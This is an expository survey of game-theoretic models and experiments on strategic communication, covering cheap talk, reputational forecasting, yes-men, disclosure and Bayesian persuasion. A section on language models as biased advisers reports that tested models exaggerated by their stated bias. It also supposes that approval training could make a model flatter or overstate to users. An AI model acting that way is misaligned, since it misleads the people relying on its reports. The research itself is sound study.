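An adviser on commission conveys nothing about a single project but may be able to convey which of two is better. In an example that Wolitzky takes from Chakraborty and Harbaugh, a seller has two goods and a buyer wants at most one. The value of each good to the buyer is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and so is the value of buying nothing, which only the buyer knows. If the seller says nothing, the buyer expects a value of 1/2 from either good and buys with probability 1/2. If the seller says which good is better, the buyer expects 2/3 from that good and buys with probability 2/3. The seller only wants a sale, so has no reason to lie about which good is better. This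 honesty may be fragile, since a small private reason to prefer selling one good could determine what the seller recommends.

Noise can also help a sender communicate. In an example of Roger Myerson's, which Blume and colleagues retell, a sender is equally likely to be type A or type B. Type A wants the listener to recognise it. Type B would rather pass for A than be recognised, but it most wants the listener to stay undecided. Over a reliable channel, A cannot identify itself because B would send the same message.

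Now suppose the sender can only release a messenger pigeon or keep it, and half of all pigeons get lost. Type A releases its pigeon and type B does not. If a pigeon arrives, the listener knows the sender is A. If none arrives, the sender is B with probability 2/3, and the listener is willing to stay undecided. That suits B, so B has no reason to release its pigeon. Both sides do better on average than they would with a reliable channel. For the adviser and the client, Goltsman and colleagues showed that if the bias is below 0.25, occasionally replacing the adviser's message with a random one can work as well as the best possible mediator.

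### How much common interest does communication need?

The bias b measures conflict of interest only when the sender always wants more of something than is good for the listener. Godfrey-Smith and Martínez needed a measure for games without that structure, such as their randomly generated games with three states and three acts. Martínez and Godfrey-Smith (2015), in *Common Interest and Signaling Games*, spell out the calculation. In each state, there are three pairs of acts that the sender and the listener might rank in the same order or in opposite orders. If D is the average number of pairs ranked in opposite orders, common interest is:

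C = 1 − D/3

In one of their games, the players disagree about two pairs in the first state, none in the second and two in the third. D is then 4/3 and C is about 0.56.

This measure doesn't account for how much the players care about each choice, so it misses compromises such as a shared second-best act that both like almost as much as their best. The 2013 study therefore added a refined measure, which includes an imaginary act in each state that gives each player their average payoff in that state. If both players prefer the compromise act to the imaginary one, the refined measure counts that as agreement.

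Informative equilibria exist even in some games that score zero on the refined measure. They depend on ambiguity, with the sender using the same signal in two states. The act that would let the listener exploit the sender in one state would be very bad for the listener in the other, so the listener settles for an act that is middling in both. Godfrey-Smith and Martínez do not claim that this works in games where one side's gain is always the other's loss.

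Communication also depends on how much the listener's best act varies from state to state. If the same act is best in every state, the listener has no use for information, however closely the sender's interests match the listener's.

Communication can be imprecise even when the score is high. The adviser and the client disagree about two investments only when the midpoint between them falls between q and q + b. With b = 0.04, that happens for at most 8% of randomly chosen pairs, so they agree about at least 92% of pairs whatever the quality, but the adviser can still send only four distinct messages. The score is useful for predicting whether informative communication is possible in a varied collection of games, but it is a poor guide to how much detail gets through in any one of them.

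A population may never reach an equilibrium even if one exists, so Martínez and Godfrey-Smith simulated populations of senders and listeners in which more successful strategies spread. They took 1,500 games at each of ten levels of common interest and started each game from 1,000 random mixtures of strategies, for a total of 15 million runs. The share of runs that ended with informative messages rose with common interest and closely matched the share of games with an informative equilibrium in the earlier study.

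When common interest was zero, a few runs still ended with informative messages, but none had settled into an informative equilibrium. In most of these runs, listeners learned to use the messages against the senders, senders changed what their messages meant, listeners adapted again, and the two sides kept repeating this cycle. These cases disappeared when the simulations allowed random changes of strategy, so they depend on the details of the model. They do show that messages can carry information for a long time while both sides keep adjusting.

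*Communication without common interest* (2020) reports an experiment that tested whether people communicate when their interests diverge. The signals had a cost, but one too small to align the two sides' interests. The participants' communication was partly informative, as theory predicts in such cases. Rubin, Bruner and colleagues (2015) had reported the same result in *Communication Without the Cooperative Principle*, which appears to be an earlier version of the study. Because the signals were not free, the experiment does not test how much people can convey by cheap talk.

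### People reveal more than the theory predicts

Cai and Wang (2003), in *Overcommunication and Bounded Rationality in Strategic Information Transmission Games*, tested Crawford and Sobel's theory more directly. Their participants were mostly undergraduates at the University of California, Los Angeles. In each round the computer paired them up and showed one of them, the sender, one of the numbers 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9. The sender sent the receiver a number, or named several and let the computer pick one. The receiver then chose an action from 1 to 9. Receivers earned most by matching the true number, and senders earned most when the action was higher than the true number by a known gap, d. No two people were paired more than once, so nobody could build a reputation.

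Because the numbers are two apart, the theory allows full honesty when the gap between the sender's and listener's preferences is small. When that gap is 4, the theory allows only babbling, in which messages carry no information. The table compares the correlations in the most informative equilibrium with those in the experiment.

| Gap d | Numbers that share a message in equilibrium | True number and message: predicted, observed | True number and action: predicted, observed |
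|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | None | 1.00, 0.92 | 1.00, 0.88 |
| 1.2 | 1 and 3; 5, 7 and 9 | 0.75, 0.90 | 0.87, 0.83 |
| 2 | 3, 5, 7 and 9 | 0.50, 0.73 | 0.71, 0.62 |
| 4 | All | 0, 0.39 | 0, 0.21 |

As the theory predicts, senders revealed less when the gap was larger. But at every gap except the smallest, they revealed more than the most informative equilibrium allows, which economists call over-communication. Receivers also relied on the messages more than they would in equilibrium. Even so, their actions tracked the truth slightly less well than predicted at gaps of 1.2 and 2, because senders and receivers often interpreted messages differently.

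With a gap of 4, the messages contained useful information, but receivers lost more by taking them too literally than they gained from it. Senders sent a 9 in 332 of 580 rounds. The true number behind a 9 averaged 5.96, but receivers chose an average action of 6.61. After a 5, the true number averaged 3.25 and the action 4.29. Receivers earned an average of 65.8 points per round, although they could have expected about 71.6 by ignoring every message and choosing 5. Senders earned an average of 36.9 points, compared with 29.5 in equilibrium.

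The pattern did not fade with practice. One group played 31 rounds with a gap of 4, and its payoffs showed no trend towards equilibrium. The pattern also did not depend on the sender seeming like an expert, since the results were similar when the sender's information was unreliable in a tenth of cases.

Cai and Wang explain the behaviour by how many steps ahead people think. The simplest sender tells the truth, and the simplest receiver believes it. A sender who expects to be believed adds 4 to the true number, as far as the scale allows, and so sends a 5 when the number is 1. A receiver who expects this subtracts 4. A sender who expects the subtraction adds still more and always sends a 9. About three quarters of the participants fitted one of these types or a similar one. This would explain why 9 was the most common message, and why 44% of the 5s were sent when the true number was 1. Senders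 who always sent a 9 were among the most common types, but so were senders who expected to be believed. The messages as a whole remained informative because this second group's messages still depended on the true number.

Some of the honesty might instead come from a dislike of lying. In an eye-tracking experiment by Wang, Spezio and Camerer, which Blume and colleagues describe, senders' pupils widened more when they told bigger lies. That could equally be a sign of guilt or of mental effort. Lafky, Lai and Lim (2022), in *Preferences vs. strategic thinking*, designed an experiment to separate the two explanations and found that most truthful messages in strategic situations were also the senders' best responses to their beliefs about the receivers. This suggests that much of the apparent honesty was self-interested.

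Minozzi and Woon (2025) report in *Numeric vs natural language messages in experimental cheap talk games* that 25 years of experiments support the prediction that people communicate less as their interests diverge, but give little or no support to the main prediction about how messages and actions correspond. The theory therefore predicts the effect of a larger bias better than it predicts what people will say.

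### Language models as advisers

In *Truthful AI Advisors*, Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues (2026) put eight language models in the adviser's role. They told each model the state (a number between 0 and 1), its own bias and the payoff rules, then asked it for one short message. They used the same 200 states at each bias level: 0, 0.01, 0.04, 0.08 and 0.12. Some prompts stressed honesty, some told the model to maximise its own payoff and some did neither. The study, including later additions, comprised 39,569 requests.

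The client was a statistical program, called a decoder, that used the recorded messages and states to estimate the average state behind each message. The researchers measured how informative the messages were on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means they reveal nothing about the state and 1 means they always reveal which twentieth of the range it lies in.

| Bias | Information in the most informative equilibrium | Information in the models' messages |
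|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.01 | 0.53 | 0.96 |
| 0.04 | 0.33 | 0.91 |
| 0.08 | 0.22 | 0.85 |
| 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.82 |

The models mostly stated the true number plus their bias. With a bias of 0.01, 99.5% of the numbers they reported were within 0.002 of that sum. Stressing honesty rather than payoff in the prompt made almost no difference. These results exclude Llama-3.3-70B because 16.4% of its outputs broke the format rules.

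This open exaggeration did not reduce the models' losses, because the decoder learned to subtract it, but vagueness would have increased them. With a bias of 0.04, a model that reveals everything to such a decoder loses 0.0016 on average, while one that uses the four equilibrium intervals loses 0.0148. The decoder estimates the model's actual habits from the record, so the model is in the position of an adviser who has committed to a rule. Being informative then leads to the smaller loss, so the high scores are not evidence that the models would stay informative if vagueness led to a smaller one.

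The researchers also tested whether the models could play the equilibrium when given its number of intervals as a hint. The four reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, then named a correct interval in 20% to 99% of their messages, depending on the model and the bias. The other four essentially never did. Following the hint usually made a model worse off, as the theory implies for a client of this kind.

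An error in the decoder nearly made these results very different. The original version took the first number in each message and fitted a single straight line from those numbers to the states. That worked for messages containing only a number, but the hint led models to write messages such as "Interval 7" or "The state is in [0.51, 0.74]". The decoder treated the 7 and the 0.51 as points on the same scale. With a bias of 0.01, GPT-5.5 named the exact equilibrium intervals in 80% of its messages, yet the decoder found only two distinct levels and an information score of 0.17.

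Hasani Balyani and colleagues fixed this by decoding numbers, intervals and interval labels separately, which raised the score to 0.54 and the number of levels to six. They also checked whether the text of each message named a correct interval that contained the true state. This check involves no statistical fitting, so it is the stronger evidence about what the models could do. They corrected a separate fault in the original method for counting intervals, which could never find more than two.

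A model can name the right intervals without working them out, because the formula is well known and probably appears in the training data. To check for this, the researchers gave the models a false hint, a count of intervals that no equilibrium could have. Gemini 3.5 Flash still gave intervals from the true equilibrium in 9% to 35% of its messages, which suggests that it was doing more than following the hint. The other models did so in at most 2% of theirs, so their success with the correct hint could have come from a remembered formula.

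A test of single prompted messages also cannot show how training on people's responses changes a model. Here the prompt stated the bias as a number, and the model received no reward for its message and could not learn from the result. Training on approval doesn't tell the model its bias but strengthens whatever kinds of answer people rated highly, and those people may not correct for a model's habits as the decoder did. A model could add 0.04 openly in this game and still have learned to flatter or overstate in ordinary conversation, where it has no stated payoff and the listener has no record of its past messages to compare with the facts.

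## Senders who want to be thought well informed

Unlike an adviser on commission, who cares how much the client invests, a commentator or an economic forecaster may care only about being thought well informed. This should favour accuracy when listeners can check the message, since being right makes the sender look well informed. But listeners often cannot check it and can only compare it with what they already believed.

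### Why the expected answer sounds more expert

Suppose the state is either A or B, and everyone knows that A has a probability of 0.8. Half of senders are experts, who always know the state. The other half are weaker senders, whose signal is right 90% of the time. The listener cannot tell the two groups apart.

If everyone reports honestly, experts say "A" 80% of the time. Weak senders say it 74% of the time, because 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74. Bayes' rule then gives the sender's standing, meaning the probability the listener assigns to the sender being an expert:

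P(expert | "A") = 0.80 / (0.80 + 0.74) ≈ 0.52

P(expert | "B") = 0.20 / (0.20 + 0.26) ≈ 0.43

A report of the state that was less likely beforehand is more often a mistake, so it makes the sender look less expert. Suppose that state is B, and a weak sender receives a signal that makes B 69% likely. If the truth never comes out, the sender still says "A", because saying "A" brings a standing of 0.52 and saying "B" only 0.43.

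Honesty by everyone is therefore not an equilibrium. If experts stay honest, weak senders replace "B" with "A" about 23% of the time, which is just often enough to make the two reports equally good for their standing. Experts then have no reason to misreport. Weak senders' overall accuracy falls only from 90% to 88%, but when the state is B, the one the listener least expects, they report it 69% of the time instead of 90%.

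The result changes if listeners later learn the truth. A correct report then gives the sender a standing of 1/(1 + 0.9), or about 0.53, and a wrong one gives zero, because experts are never wrong. The weak sender who saw B can expect a standing of about 0.36 from saying "B" and 0.16 from saying "A", and so does better by being honest. With these numbers, this holds as long as listeners learn the truth in at least 30% of cases.

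*Media Bias and Reputation* (Gentzkow and Shapiro, 2005) models news outlets that want to be thought well informed. In the model, outlets bias their reports even though this can leave everyone in the market worse off. The model predicts less bias when consumers get independent evidence about the true state of the world, and competition between separately owned outlets can also reduce it.

### Yes-men

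In many jobs nobody ever learns the truth, so the boss can only judge an employee's work against the boss's own opinion. *A Theory of "Yes Men"* (Prendergast, 1993) showed how this leads employees to conform to that opinion.

Overcoming Bias' *Why Yes Men* explains the mechanism using a boss who wants to know some number, such as the best setting for a machine. An employee can investigate, and the harder they work, the more precise their estimate. The boss has a rougher estimate. To encourage effort, the boss pays more the closer the employee's report is to the boss's estimate. This rewards effort, because both estimates are centred on the true number, but it also rewards finding out what the boss thinks. An employee who measures 10 and has overheard the boss say 6 earns most by reporting 6, and then the boss learns nothing from the investigation.

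Incentive pay therefore makes employees work harder but report less honestly. Prendergast concluded that a firm may do best to give up such pay, and that the urge to conform probably leads to more centralised decisions. However, Ewerhart and Schmitz (2000) showed in *"Yes Men," Integrity, and the Optimal Design of Incentive Contracts* that a suitably designed contract can get the employee both to work and to report honestly, so the problem lies in the simple contract and not in subjective evaluation as such. *Yes Men in Tournaments* (2007) suggests evaluating employees by committee, so that no single supervisor's opinion matters as much.

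Overcoming Bias objects instead that, on this account, a boss should hide their opinion until the employee has reported, but real bosses of yes-men usually make their views plain. The essay suggests that these bosses have their own bosses, who take disagreement between a manager and their subordinates as a sign that the manager is incompetent. That is plausible, but the essay offers no evidence for it.

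Kim and Ryu argue in *Yes-Men and No-Men* that when only the employee knows how accurate their information is, they may also defy an instruction in order to look competent.

### Forecasters whose predictions are checked

Later feedback solved the problem in the example with states A and B, but Ottaviani and Sørensen (2006) showed in *Reputational cheap talk* that this success is unusual. In their model, an expert receives a signal about the state and sends a free message to an evaluator. The evaluator later sees the true state, compares it with the message and forms an opinion of the expert's ability. The expert cares only about that opinion. In the basic version, experts don't know their own ability.

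With two states and two signals, honest reporting works unless the evaluator's prior probability for the likelier state is higher than the chance that an average expert's signal is right. Suppose that the senders in the earlier example did not know which kind they were. Their signals are right 95% of the time on average, so they would report B honestly if A had a prior probability of 0.8, but not if it had one of 0.96. At 0.96, even a sender who received signal B would think A more likely and would say "A" to have the best chance of being right. Everyone would therefore say "A", and the evaluator would learn nothing.

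If signals are continuous, honest reporting fails under almost any prior. For example, suppose everyone expects inflation of about 2%, but a forecaster's private analysis points to 6%. If the analysis is as reliable as the common view, the forecaster's best estimate is 4%. The evaluator believes that forecasters report what their analysis showed, and thinks better of them the closer the report is to the outcome. The forecaster therefore pretends that the analysis showed 4%. Experts move their reports towards what everybody expected because they fear that an extreme prediction will seem to come from a poor signal.

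Evaluators who understand this incentive will not take the reported number at face value, so exact reporting breaks down, much as it did for the adviser with a known bias. In the inflation example, there is an equilibrium in which the forecaster says only whether the analysis pointed above or below 2%. In *Professional Advice* (1999), Ottaviani and Sørensen likewise found that experts could convey at most the direction of their information, not its intensity. If the prior and the error in the analysis both have a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, a report of "above" leads the listener to expect about 3.1%, whether the analysis showed 2.1% or 6%. With normal distributions, learning only the direction still reduces the listener's expected squared error by about 64% as much as learning the exact signal would.

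This equilibrium doesn't mislead the listener on average, but nobody gains from the lost detail. If experts value reputation in proportion to their expected ability, they can expect the same reputation under every equilibrium.

Ottaviani and Sørensen did find exceptions. An expert whose signal is either exactly right or pure noise reports it truthfully, because any other report has no chance of being exactly right. Experts also report truthfully when nobody has any prior expectation about the state, because there is then no expected answer to move towards.

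Experts who know their own ability also gain by exaggerating if the evaluator takes the report to be their final estimate rather than the raw signal. Able experts hold extreme views more often, since they have better reasons to depart from the common expectation, so an extreme report makes an expert look able. In the two-state examples, some information gets through however strong the prior is, because the most able experts are confident enough to contradict the prior, and doing so becomes a sign of ability.

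An expert who wants to look better than the others behaves exactly like one who just wants to look good, provided that the experts' errors are unrelated and each expert's payoff is an average over the possible abilities of all the experts. This may not hold in a contest that gives the whole prize to the expert with the highest reputation.

### Advisers who avoid a true statement

Listeners may also wonder whose side a sender is on. In *Political Correctness*, Morris (2001) studied an adviser who wants exactly what the listener wants but cannot prove it. In one application, an investor asks a financial adviser about a risky asset. Good advisers want what is best for the investor, while bad ones have surplus stock to sell and always want the investor to buy more. The investor acts on the advice, sees how the asset performs, revises their opinion of the adviser and later consults the same adviser.

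Suppose that half of advisers are good, that their signals are right 75% of the time, and that bad advisers care equally about the two decisions. Bad advisers then always say "buy". If good advisers report honestly, the investor's belief that the adviser is good changes from 0.50 as follows:

| Advice | How the asset performs | New probability that the adviser is good |
|---|---|---|
| "Buy" | Well | 0.43 |
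| "Buy" | Badly | 0.20 |
| "Don't buy" | Well or badly | 1.00 |

An adviser who says "buy" loses standing. Being proved right reduces the loss but cannot reverse it, because bad advisers say "buy" more often than good ones whether or not buying is the right choice. Morris's opening example is a social scientist who is not racist but has concluded that affirmative action is a poor remedy for racism. Racists also oppose affirmative action, so saying this would make the social scientist look racist.

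Morris's good adviser wants a good reputation only so that the investor will listen to good advice later. This can tempt the adviser to lie, but with the numbers above and Morris's payoffs, good advisers stop reporting honestly only if the second decision matters about 12 times as much to them as the first. As Morris points out, reputation distorts advice when the current decision is relatively unimportant, so the distortion does less harm.

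If the later decision matters enough, good advisers' wish to set themselves apart from bad ones stops any information from getting through in the first period. Once good advisers often say "don't buy" regardless of their signal, the investor pays less attention to it, so saying it falsely does less harm. Saying "buy" also becomes more damaging to an adviser's standing, so bad advisers have less reason to say it, and eventually both kinds of adviser babble.

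These results depend on the adviser having imperfect information that nobody can verify. If advisers knew the state for certain and cared enough about the later decision, all of them telling the truth would be an equilibrium, because any mistake would expose them as bad. *Careerist experts and political incorrectness* (Chen and Ishida, 2015) describes the opposite behaviour, in which unbiased experts take an unpopular position for the sake of their reputation.

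### Does concern for reputation help or harm?

Concern for reputation had better effects in earlier models. As Morris recounts, Sobel in 1985 and Bénabou and Laroque in 1992 assumed that good advisers tell the truth and that bad ones want the listener to do the opposite of what is right. Bad advisers then sometimes tell the truth to build a reputation they can exploit later. Good advisers lose nothing by being honest, since no particular statement is typical of bad advisers. Concern for reputation harms good advice in Morris's model because everyone knows the direction of bad advisers' bias.

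Morris found that advisers' concern for their reputations can still help the listener in two ways. Bad advisers may give less biased advice to protect their standing, and the listener learns whom to trust next time. The harm is that good advisers stay silent, and any of these three effects can be the largest. If good advisers remain honest even when it hurts their standing, the listener benefits from keeping track of reputations.

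Ottaviani and Sørensen's model has no such benefits to offset the loss. Their expert has no stake in the listener's action, so the only motive to mislead is the concern for reputation. Their result is therefore a warning about otherwise disinterested experts, and gives no reason to stop keeping records on advisers who have something to sell.

The effect of feedback also differs between models. In the simple example, feedback restores honesty if the listener doubts the sender's competence and the prior is moderate. If signals vary continuously, feedback is rarely enough for full honesty, though the sender still conveys some of the information. If the listener doubts the sender's motives, the sender may have to choose between being right and looking trustworthy.

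### Bullshit

The weak sender who says "A" because it sounds expert is close to what the philosopher Harry Frankfurt called a bullshitter, someone who speaks without caring whether what they say is true. A liar has to keep track of the truth to hide it, whereas a bullshitter ignores it and mainly wants to hide their ignorance and indifference. Frankfurt called bullshit "a greater enemy of truth than lies are", and thought it is common when people have to speak about subjects they know too little about.

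Srivastava, Mylovanov and Vohra (2024), in *Bayesian Bullshit*, tested this judgement in the adviser-client game. With probability p, the adviser knows the project's quality and has the usual bias, b. Otherwise the adviser knows nothing and simply prefers either larger or smaller investments. The client knows p and which way ignorant advisers lean, but not which kind of adviser is speaking. The adviser can send one of two messages, "low" or "high".

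Ignorant advisers who prefer larger investments always say "high". As before, an informed adviser says "high" for qualities above a boundary t, which is now:

t = [3 − 4bp − √(16b²p² + 8(b − 1)p + 9)] / (4p)

If p = 1, this reduces to 0.5 − 2b, the boundary in the ordinary game. If ignorant advisers prefer smaller investments, they always say "low" and the boundary becomes:

t = [4(1 − b)p − 3 + √(16b²p² − 8(b + 1)p + 9)] / (4p)

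The table applies these formulas to a bias of 0.2. The client's average loss covers both informed and ignorant advisers.

| Ignorant advisers | Boundary | Investment after "low" | Investment after "high" | Client's average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.061 |
| 10%, always say "high" | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.54 | 0.064 |
| 10%, always say "low" | 0.23 | 0.24 | 0.61 | 0.054 |

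Ignorant advisers who talk every project up leave the client worse off, as Frankfurt would expect. But the client does better if a tenth of advisers know nothing and talk every project down. The client then takes "low" less seriously and invests 0.24 after hearing it. Informed advisers want somewhat more investment than is wise, so they now say "low" about more projects. The two messages then divide the range more evenly, and the client learns more from them. If informed advisers had kept the boundary between the messages at 0.10, the ignorant ones would have raised the client's loss to 0.073.

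Srivastava and colleagues found that this benefit disappears if ignorant advisers are too common. They also found that when some ignorant advisers lean one way and some the other, informed advisers can convey some information even with a bias between 0.25 and 0.5, where ordinary cheap talk conveys none.

The model is a counterexample to the claim that bullshit is always worse than lying, but it leaves out Frankfurt's reason for worrying. He doubted that people are as good at recognising bullshit as they think. The client in the model knows exactly how common ignorant advisers are and which way they lean, and allows correctly for both.

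### What senders do in practice

Field evidence shows senders matching their audience, but it rarely shows why. In a study of American daily newspapers, Gentzkow and Shapiro measured how often each paper used phrases typical of one party's politicians, such as "personal accounts" for the privatisation of social security. They compared this slant with political donations in the areas each paper served, and concluded that papers were adapting their slant to what customers wanted, according to Marginal Revolution's *Is "media bias" just good business?* (2006). The match between slant and donations could arise because readers think a paper more reliable when it agrees with them, as in the reputation model, or because they just enjoy agreement.

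Laboratory experiments can control what the sender wants. In Meloso, Nunnari and Ottaviani's *Looking into crystal balls* (2023), participants played reporters, who privately received information about a state, and evaluators, who later saw the state and judged how well informed the reporter was. The experimenters varied how uncertain the state was beforehand. Reporters told the truth more often when the state was more uncertain, as the theory predicts, but misreporting was common even when honesty could have been an equilibrium.

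Evaluators had trouble working out what reporters were doing. They gave more weight to a correct report when reporters were more likely to misreport, although in theory they should have given it less. When a computer program replaced the evaluators, reporters learned to respond to it in their own best interest, and told the truth when the state was very uncertain and the program was credulous. An earlier version of *Looking into Crystal Balls* also reported many truthful messages from people who would have gained by lying. In Bocconi University's *why pundits can be unreliable*, Ottaviani advises firms to trust experts more when the outcome is uncertain, and less when the firm already has a good idea of the answer.

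*The Supply of Motivated Beliefs* (Thaler, 2021) tested whether paying people to seem truthful makes them truthful. The participants were American social media users. One question was whether undocumented immigrants in Texas had a higher or lower rate of violent felonies than the 213 per 100,000 among US citizens. Receivers first stated how likely they thought each answer was. Senders learned the correct answer, then chose whether to send a true or a false message for each of 11 beliefs the receiver might have stated. Receivers then rated how likely the message was to be true. Only some senders earned more for a higher rating.

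Paying senders for the rating raised the share of false messages by 7.3 percentage points, from roughly 21% to 29%. The increase came from cases where the truth was unwelcome to the receiver's party. Paid senders were 7.1 percentage points more likely to send a false message if it suited the receiver's party than if the true one did. This comparison held the receiver's stated belief fixed, so senders were catering to what they thought receivers wanted to believe, not only to what receivers already believed. Unpaid senders showed no such pattern.

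Thaler explains this with a receiver who adds λ/2 to the rating that Bayes' rule would justify if the news is welcome, and subtracts λ/2 if it is not, within the limits of 0 and 1. Suppose that this receiver expects honesty. A welcome message gets a rating of 1 and an unwelcome one gets 1 − λ/2. A sender who replaces an unwelcome truth with a welcome falsehood therefore gains λ/2 in rating. If the sender values telling the truth at τ and each unit of rating at γ, honesty survives only if:

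τ/γ ≥ λ/2

When receivers are unbiased, λ is zero and honesty is always an equilibrium. Language models trained on people's approval may face a similar incentive to be sycophantic, which means agreeing with views that are false or unsound.

Here, λ measures the sender's belief about the receiver, which may be wrong. Thaler's senders were right that party affected how receivers judged messages, but on average they overestimated the effect. Receivers knew whether their sender was paid for the rating, yet rated paid and unpaid senders as equally truthful.

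In a second experiment, receivers first rated messages from a computer, which ruled out the possibility that they were reacting to what they thought were the senders' intentions. Each message stated only whether the right answer was above or below a number that the receiver had already judged equally likely to be too high or too low. An unbiased receiver therefore could not tell from the content whether a message was true, but receivers still tended to believe messages that suited their party. Senders then chose which of the computer's messages to present as true to such a receiver. Senders who were paid based on the rating chose the false message 8.5 percentage points more often than those who were not, again an increase of about a third. When the question was political, most senders were willing to pay to learn the receiver's party, and they used what they learned to choose more false messages.

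## True statements chosen for their effect

Thaler's senders could replace an unwelcome truth with a falsehood. Many senders cannot, because listeners can check their claims and punish false ones. These senders can still choose what to investigate and which facts to reveal. Kartik (2008), in *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, places cheap talk at one extreme and at the other verifiable disclosure, where a sender can withhold information but not lie.

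### Why silence can reveal everything

An adviser on commission conveys nothing about a single project through cheap talk. Suppose the adviser now has a certificate proving the project's exact quality, and can either show it or keep quiet. As before, every quality from 0 to 1 is equally likely, and the client invests an amount equal to the quality they expect.

If no adviser ever showed a certificate, the client would invest 0.5. Advisers with a quality above 0.5 would then gain by showing theirs. Once they do, only advisers with a quality below 0.5 stay silent, so the client invests 0.25 after silence. Advisers with a quality between 0.25 and 0.5 then gain by showing theirs, which lowers the investment after silence to 0.125, and so on. Economists call this process unravelling. It stops only when the client invests nothing after silence and every adviser with a quality above zero has shown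 a certificate.

In *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, Grossman (1981) considered a seller with no competitors and no repeat customers, who has the most to gain from misleading people. The seller has a box that holds between 0 and 100 apples, and may be vague about the number but may not lie. If the seller claims at least six apples, buyers conclude that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have claimed at least seven. If the seller makes no claim, they conclude that the box is empty. Buyers assume the worst quality consistent with the claim, so the seller gains nothing by being vague. By the same reasoning, if an adviser on commission says that the quality is "at least 0.5", the client should invest 0.5, not 0.75.

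Milgrom (1981) proved in *Good News and Bad News* that a salesman who can conceal data about a product but not misstate it will conceal nothing that matters to a buyer who interprets his reports correctly. The salesman can always reveal everything, so whatever he reports instead must leave the buyer with at least as high an opinion of the product as the full facts would. But such a buyer cannot overestimate the product on average. Since the buyer's estimates are never too low and are right on average, they must be right every time.

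The proof requires the buyer to act on whatever evidence arrives. Otherwise babbling is an equilibrium here too.

If these conditions hold, a law that forces sellers to disclose what they know adds nothing to a law against lying. But the conditions are demanding, because claims have to be easy to explain and to check. In Grossman's example, a doctor can easily prove which medical school they attended, but they might have to give the patient four years of medical training to explain their contribution to the study of ulcers. The claim "I am the best ulcer doctor in the world" is easy to understand but impossible to verify. A warranty can sometimes replace a claim. A car's build quality is hard to describe, but anyone can see whether the car breaks down, and buyers will be suspicious of a seller who offers less than full cover against breakdowns.

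Milgrom also considered a buyer who can take in only some of the facts. If the salesman can report only k of them, there is an equilibrium in which he reports the k most favourable. The buyer assumes that the unreported facts are no more favourable than the least favourable one reported. The buyer is not misled on average but learns less than the salesman knows.

### When silence has an innocent explanation

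Milgrom pointed out that his main result assumes the buyer can tell when the salesman is concealing something. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, studied what happens when listeners are unsure whether the sender has any information. He wanted to explain why managers withhold information, such as earnings forecasts, whose release would change the share price but not the company's future earnings.

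Suppose that a share r of advisers have no certificate and no way to prove that they lack one. Advisers with good projects still show their certificates, but those with poor projects can now pass for advisers who have nothing to show. Let t be the quality at which an adviser is indifferent between showing a certificate and staying silent. The client's investment after silence must then also be t, and it must equal the average quality of all the projects whose advisers are silent:

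t = [0.5r + (1 − r)t²/2] / [r + (1 − r)t]

The solution is t = √r/(1 + √r).

| Advisers with no certificate | Qualities that the others hide | Client's average loss | Client's average loss if nobody hid a certificate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | None | 0 | 0 |
| 1% | Below 0.09 | 0.003 | 0.001 |
| 10% | Below 0.24 | 0.019 | 0.008 |
| 50% | Below 0.41 | 0.057 | 0.042 |

Advisers can hide a good deal even when the client has only a little doubt about whether they have a certificate. If one adviser in ten has none, the rest hide almost a quarter of their projects, and the client's average loss is more than twice what it would be if they hid nothing. The client still judges silent advisers' projects correctly on average, but an adviser who hides a worthless project gets an investment of 0.24 instead of zero. Advisers without a certificate also get 0.24, although their projects have an average quality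 of 0.5.

### Listeners who are not sceptical enough

Unravelling also fails if some listeners do not treat silence as bad news. Suppose that every adviser has a certificate again, but a fifth of clients ignore the silence and invest 0.5. The other clients correctly infer the average quality of the hidden projects and invest that amount. If advisers cannot tell which kind of client they face, they hide every quality below 1/6. The hidden projects then have an average quality of 0.083, so the other clients invest 0.083.

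When the adviser stays silent, the trusting clients have an average loss of 0.176, more than twice that of a client with no adviser, even though nobody has told them anything false. Over all projects their average loss is only about 0.03, because advisers with qualities above 1/6 still show their certificates.

Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, found this kind of partial disclosure in a laboratory game, where senders revealed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. How much they withheld was closely related to how they expected receivers to act. These expectations were accurate on average, unlike those of Thaler's senders. The receivers' actions and stated beliefs suggested that many were not sceptical enough about withheld information.

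The finding applies to receivers who did not get repeated feedback. People who regularly find out what a sender withheld may learn to distrust silence, but someone buying a house or choosing a surgeon gets few chances to learn this way.

### Choosing what to investigate

A sender who must report every finding can still influence what the findings are. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) illustrates this with a prosecutor who wants as many convictions as possible and a judge who wants every verdict to be correct. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The judge considers convicting an innocent defendant as bad as acquitting a guilty one, and so convicts if the probability of guilt is at least 50%.

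The prosecutor chooses the investigation, for example by deciding whom to subpoena and which forensic tests to order, and must report the full result. The judge acquits everyone if there is no investigation, and convicts only the guilty 30% if the investigation always uncovers the truth. Of 100 defendants, the best investigation for the prosecutor incriminates all 30 guilty ones and 30 of the 70 innocent ones. An incriminated defendant is then exactly 50% likely to be guilty, so the judge convicts all 60.

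| Investigation | Convictions per 100 defendants | Correct verdicts per 100 | Average squared error of the judge's belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 70 | 0.21 |
| Prosecutor's choice | 60 | 70 | 0.15 |
| Complete | 30 | 100 | 0 |

The judge knows exactly how the investigation works and why the prosecutor chose it. Their belief in a defendant's guilt falls to 0 in 40% of cases and rises to 50% in the other 60%, so on average it is still 30%. Under Bayes' rule, the average belief after any investigation must equal the belief before it. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that this is the only constraint, so for any set of beliefs with the right average, some investigation produces it. A belief that averages 30% cannot reach 50% in more than 60% of cases, so even lies, hints or selective evidence could not get the prosecutor more convictions from a judge who reasons correctly.

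The investigation makes the judge's beliefs more accurate, but as with the seeker who went south, the decisions are no better. The judge now convicts 30 innocent people instead of acquitting 30 guilty ones.

Under the investigation that gets the prosecutor the most convictions, the judge acquits only when certain that the defendant is innocent. If any guilty defendants were going free, the prosecutor could gain by incriminating them too. When the judge convicts, they are only just sure enough to do so, because if they were any surer, the prosecutor could incriminate a few more innocent people without losing any convictions.

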